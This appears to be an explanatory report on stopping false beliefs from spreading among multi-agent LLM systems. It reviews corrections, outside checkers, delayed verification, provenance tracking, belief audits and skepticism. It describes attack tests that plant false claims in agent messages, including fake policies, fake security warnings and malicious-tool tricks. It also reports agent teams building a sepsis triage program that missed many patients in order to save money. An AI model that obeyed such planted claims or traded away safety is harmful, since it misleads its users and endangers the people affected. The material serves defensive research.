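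Corrections have a mixed record among people too, since the rumor of a poison in Tennessee outlasted the announcement meant to correct it. Engineers, however, can send a correction to every agent at once. But official wording also helps false claims spread, so agents that accept anything resembling a correction will accept a mistaken one. Corrections should therefore come through a channel that the agents cannot write to, and should include the evidence. "A save succeeded at 10:42" is better than "the database is fine", because an agent can try a save itself.

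### Checkers with outside evidence

Someone has to find out that a claim is false before anyone can correct it. In Tennessee, laboratories and safety officials who had not been in the building when people fell ill did this. A group of agents could use an agent or an ordinary program to test claims against evidence the group did not produce. To test the claim that the database is read-only, it would only need to try to save one record.

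Where a checker gets its evidence matters more than who the checker is. A checker that searched the simulated web would probably have confirmed the false claims, because it would have found the articles that other agents had written. A checker needs evidence that the group can't edit, such as the database itself or a protected copy of the manual.

Agents are poor at checking their own work. Xie and colleagues had agents review and revise their own messages before sending them. When an attacker presented a false claim as company policy or an urgent security warning, this self-review kept the claim out of the finished work in only 1 to 19 percent of runs, depending on the software and the wording. An agent that rereads its own message has no new evidence, and the false claim is still in its context.

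In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested asking agents to check one another, using teams of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

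No program could meet both the safety and cost requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and sending one home cost $500, so treating only 27 patients and sending the rest home would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how far agents would sacrifice safety to save money, and whether a team would choose differently from a single agent.

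Teams usually made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

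Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and sending everything to the manager for review. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Some teams improved, but no form of review consistently made them perform as well as a single agent.

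It worked better when the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any programmer's files. On the sepsis task, this was effective with three of the five models and worked inconsistently with the other two. Adding a written safety specification from the manager gave the most reliable results on both tasks, although an 8-point gap remained for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

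The lead seems to have helped because it had a reason to look at the whole program. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the average 24-point gap. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less when others could act instead.

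That percentage may be inaccurate because an AI model identified the behaviors from the transcripts after being given each run's outcome, though it had to support each behavior with a quotation. The behaviors also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

The experiment did not involve a spreading false belief, and every model was a version of Claude. Still, the twenty agents repairing a program would face the same problem, because any of them could try one save and each could reasonably leave it to another. Making one agent responsible for testing claims that block the others' work would take very little effort.

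Two outbreaks offer a loose parallel. In the long one in Derashe, clinics passed the problem to higher officials, while in the short one in West Bengal, a small team took responsibility for the whole question. The outbreaks differed in too many other ways to prove much. A lead can also be wrong, and its position may spread its mistakes further, so it should publish its test results along with its conclusions.

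### When a check arrives late

Checking takes time, and agents keep working while they wait. By the time a correction arrives, they may have changed their answer, so the correction addresses an error that no longer exists. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) shows that delayed corrections can make an error larger under certain conditions.

The simplest version of the model tracks one number, *x*, which is the error in a group's estimate. If the agents think a job will take 12 hours and it will really take 11, the error is 1. At each step, the checker subtracts a fraction *g* of the error from two steps earlier:

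$$x(t+1) = x(t) - g\,x(t-2)$$

Suppose the error has stayed at 1 long enough that the checker's first two corrections both respond to an error of 1. The table shows the results of moderate and strong corrections.

| Step | Error with *g* = 0.5 | Error with *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −1.40 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −1.56 |
| 5 | −0.75 | −1.08 |
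| 6 | −0.50 | 0.04 |
| 7 | −0.13 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

With *g* = 0.5, the estimate is exactly right at step 2, but the checker is still responding to the original error and pushes the estimate too low. It then pushes the estimate too high for the same reason. The swings shrink until the error settles at zero. With *g* = 0.8, the swings grow from 1.56 to 2.15 and then to 3.20 at step 13.

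The boundary lies where swings neither grow nor shrink. To find it, substitute *x*(*t*) = *z*ᵗ into the equation, which gives *z*³ − *z*² + *g* = 0. The swings keep their size when the complex number *z* has length 1. As *g* rises from zero, this first happens when *z* turns by 36 degrees per step, so that a full swing takes ten steps, and *g* is then 2 sin 18°, or about 0.618. For a delay of τ steps, the limit is

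$$g_{\max} = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4\tau+2}\right)$$

In this model, the upper limit on correction strength is 1 for a delay of one step and about 0.285 for a delay of five, so a slower checker has to make weaker corrections.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the checker always knows the truth and that agents apply every correction in full. It also treats the error as a number that can be positive or negative. This makes sense for an estimate of time or cost, but many claims are simply true or false. Once an agent has dropped the false claim that the database is read-only, further corrections can't make it wrong in the opposite direction.

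Grounding in a fact therefore changes the result. Itkin proves that an error will settle at zero if it cannot fall below zero and nothing keeps pushing it up. In the example with *g* = 0.8, the error would go from 1 to 0.2 to 0 and stay there. This protection can fail if something keeps bringing the error back, as a network that drops every few minutes might. In Itkin's example with a one-step delay and a constant push toward error, the error repeats the cycle 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever.

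Experiments give the mathematical model limited support. In one, agents running on six AI models estimated eight numerical quantities while software calculated the corrections and told the agents to follow them. With a delay of five steps and *g* = 0.5, well above the limit of 0.285 for that delay, the group's estimate missed the true value in both directions in 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the AI model. With immediate corrections, this happened in at most 4 percent of runs. Because the software imposed the correction rule, the experiment shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but not that ordinary fact-checking works this way.

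A larger experiment came closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents answered 400 factual questions in the presence of four fixed wrong answers, with feedback from a checker that was either immediate or five steps late. On one set of questions, the share of correct answers was about 60 percent with immediate feedback and 61 percent with late feedback. On the other set, it was about 78 percent with immediate feedback and 79 percent with late feedback. Itkin could not determine whether the delay made errors fluctuate more, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

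On this evidence, engineers have reason to limit the strength of slow corrections when agents share a numerical estimate, but little reason to soften a correction about whether a database accepts saves.

### Records of where a claim came from

When an outbreak begins, investigators ask patients what they saw and heard, and whom they were with. This helps with diagnosis, but the Tennessee survey had to rely on what students remembered a month later. Software can record the same information about AI agents as it happens and use it to stop a claim before the next agent reads it.

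Xie and colleagues built a system that intercepts each message between agents, splits it into individual claims, and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through a claim that follows from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the system returns the message to its sender for revision, along with the conflicting evidence.

Many claims will be neither confirmed nor contradicted. The fast mode passes these on labeled as uncertain. The balanced mode checks only those from agents with wide influence, such as a coordinator, and the strict mode checks all of them. To check a claim, the system consults a knowledge base that the researchers prepared and asks another model to judge the evidence.

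The researchers tested the system in three software frameworks by planting a false claim in the agents' messages. The table also includes self-review and AGrail, an existing filter that accepts or rejects whole messages. Token counts are a rough measure of cost.

| Defense | Final work free of the false claim | Final work free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 13,000 |
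| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,000 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 31,000 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 58,000 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 20,000 |

The fast mode gives most of the strict mode's benefit at little more than a third of the cost. Engineers should also measure how much work the agents finish. AGrail often stopped the false claim, but the group then rarely produced anything usable, perhaps because the filter also discarded useful parts of messages.

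A record does almost nothing to stop a false claim unless the software acts on it. When Xie and colleagues kept the record and the checks but removed the power to block or return messages, only 3.1 percent of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no defense. The reduced system used about 35,000 tokens per run for that small improvement.

The full system also failed to stop some false security warnings in LangGraph, a framework where workers communicate through a supervisor. The warnings still reached the finished work in 23 percent of runs in every mode. The knowledge base may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Researchers who plant a false claim can make sure that the right answer is available, but no knowledge base is likely to mention whether a particular database accepted saves this morning. For such claims, the record would mainly be useful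 for showing that all twenty reports go back to one failed save, so that someone knows to try again.

None of the measures that seemed to end human outbreaks closely resembled provenance tracking, because tracing a rumor helps an investigator more than it helps a frightened pupil. Provenance tracking is probably more useful for agents than for people.

### Auditable belief updates

A more ambitious proposal would apply the same idea to everything an agent believes. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents store important beliefs outside the model, in a form that software can inspect. Each belief would have a strength, an uncertainty level, links to its evidence, a rating of its source's reliability, and a score for how open the belief is to manipulation.

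The model would propose a change to a belief, and the change would enter memory only after the software had verified the evidence. The software would treat sources with the same origin as depending on the same evidence, so the three articles about the nonexistent Xiaomi wristband would not count as three independent reports.

The software would also limit how much a belief could change at once. The largest allowed change in its strength is

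$$B = \eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

Here *Q* measures the quality of the evidence, including whether the sources are independent, and *u* is the uncertainty about the claim. The term *r* measures signs of pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η sets the overall scale. As an example with invented numbers, suppose η is 1 and *u* is 0.2. A claim with a repeatable test might have *Q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, which allows a change of 0.65. An urgent claim that many agents repeat but that rests on one failed save might have *Q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.6, which allows a change of only 0.06.

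Oddly, this formula allows less change when an agent is more uncertain, although an unsure agent usually has the most to learn from good evidence. The rule protects an undecided agent from manipulation, but it could also slow a correction.

Li and colleagues have tested only parts of the proposal so far. Some of their results come from simulations in which they assumed how beliefs would change. In a test of 1,013 deceptive requests involving images, a prototype reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 68 percent to 8 percent, while blocking 2.5 percent of harmless cases. In a test of 400 attempts to trick an agent into using a malicious tool, it reduced the success rate from 6.5 percent to zero. A simple list of trusted tools did equally well, so this test doesn't show that the more complicated system is necessary.

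In the most relevant test, one agent running on GPT-4o-mini received misleading information over four rounds. Some of it came from several sources with one origin, and some shifted a belief in small steps. The agent stored 74 of 240 unsafe changes without protection and none with the full system. The system also blocked none of the 219 harmless changes that the agent had approved.

When the researchers removed the checks for common origins and for accumulated small changes, the number of unsafe changes returned to 74. Those two checks therefore mattered a great deal in this test, but the researchers had designed the misleading information to target the weaknesses that the checks address. They have not yet tested the system with interacting agents or against forged records of where a claim came from.

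Li and colleagues' system is more like a medical record than like any measure used to end outbreaks. A doctor can use a medical record to look up who made a diagnosis and on what evidence, and can reconsider the diagnosis if a test turns out to be faulty. A similar record would be valuable for agents that work for months, but a log of claims and a few direct tests would probably be enough for a group that works for an afternoon.

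### More skeptical agents

Making agents believe less of what other agents tell them can backfire, even though it is in theory the simplest defense against false beliefs. Two tests that Anthropic ran in August 2026 show why.

One test measured how well an agent makes decisions when one of its sources lies. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time even when the dishonest scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

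In the other test, all the agents were honest, but each knew something the others did not. Groups of four discussed a decision between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, while those favoring the right one were divided among them, so each agent had to mention what only it knew and the others had to take it seriously. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups on other models.

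Random guessing between the two options would have been right half the time. The weaker groups did much worse because discussion led them toward the conclusion that their shared facts supported. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The groups failed because their agents did not share the evidence or did not accept it from one another.

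Making agents more skeptical in general would help in the test with the liar but hurt in the test with scattered facts. Suppose an agent accepts a report only if a second agent supports it. It will reject the liar's claims, because no honest scout will support them. But it will also reject a decisive fact that only one agent knows, because no other agent can confirm it. Making the agent more trusting would have the opposite effects.

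Anthropic argues from these tests that a single level of trust cannot be right for both situations, though it did not test the same model at different levels of skepticism. Experiments by Xu and colleagues support the argument, because a model trained only to resist false stories often rejected its peers when they were right. However, Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's tests, so a better model can improve on both at once.

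Telling agents to be skeptical may also work less well in practice than in simple experiments. When Banerjee and Moghaddas told agents to be cautious, the agents rejected every claim, but they knew little more than how many peers agreed. On the simulated web, where agents could read detailed articles, the reminder to judge the evidence reduced acceptance by less than 5 points.

In human outbreaks, too, skepticism can help or harm. Indifference to the gas rumor seemed to protect students in Singapore, but in Tennessee some people distrusted the test results and talked of a cover-up. Telling everyone to be more suspicious would not have helped them tell a false rumor from a true announcement.

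People handle this problem partly through institutions that make trust depend on the circumstances. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and that people who lie risk their reputations. Agents usually have no reputation to lose, and no colleague remembers their mistakes.

Engineers could supply some of this themselves. In the test with the liar, the standard for good performance was a simple rule that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it, and software could keep a similar tally of contradictions for real agents. When facts are scattered among agents, each agent could instead list what it knows before anyone states a preference, and one agent could then decide with the full list in its context. The near-perfect results for single agents suggest that this would work well if the agents report everything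 and the list fits.
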